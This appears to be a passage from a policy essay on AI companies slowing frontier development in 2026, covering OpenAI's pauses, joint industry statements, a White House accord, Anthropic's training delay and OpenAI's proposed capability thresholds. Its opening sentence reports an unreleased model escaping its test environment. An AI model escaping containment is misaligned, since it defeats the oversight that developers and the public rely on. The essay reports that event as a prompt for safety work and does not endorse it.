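OpenAI then slowed down alone anyway. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that in September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models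 for safety and security work. It released new models in November. These pauses show that a leading company can survive delays of a few weeks. But they followed visible failures, and using each generation of AI to align the next safely also requires waiting while people look for faults that haven't yet caused trouble.

In September several companies also said they wanted to slow down together. Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities. He had seen little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now thought an extra year or two before AI became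 critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Amodei proposed that companies start by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check the companies' promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately and OpenAI followed, but Mowshowitz says that neither has provided everything it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. This shortfall is discouraging if the race is a stag hunt, because each company needs good information about the others before it can safely hold back. Amodei also warned that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

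Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A board committee should also meet by then to review compliance. These measures could make it harder to skip tests unnoticed. They don't limit how fast a company can build the next model, so a careful signatory can still lose its lead to a hasty one.

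### What has changed since October

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run until January, although no incident had prompted it to. The delay of at least six weeks gives the company time to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if necessary. Six weeks would be enough for two generations in the illustration. The delay is the best evidence so far that a company near the front will use lead time for safety before something goes wrong.

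Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blogger at Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The blogger still believes the company postponed something, because its October stock-market filing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new models on 9 November, so the delay did it little harm in the short term.

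Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for alignment and security work during that time. This partly answers the doubt about where companies will put their AI labour, since safety work gets the newest model first. But two weeks is short, and the company decides which research counts as safety work. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

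He wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Over six generations, the waits would add up to between a year and a year and a half, at least as long as the usual American lead over China. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could continue capability research with their older models. Even so, a rule on this scale would probably need China to slow down too.

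On the same day, 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and raise those limits as safeguards improve. Companies would measure capability using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other tests. Before crossing each threshold, they would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. Such an agreement would suit a chain well, because companies could take the next step only once they had the evidence, however long that took.

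Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes large gaps in OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI doesn't specify where to put the first limit, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to one that didn't. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI argues that without shared standards, a company that slows down can't know whether its rivals are doing the same.
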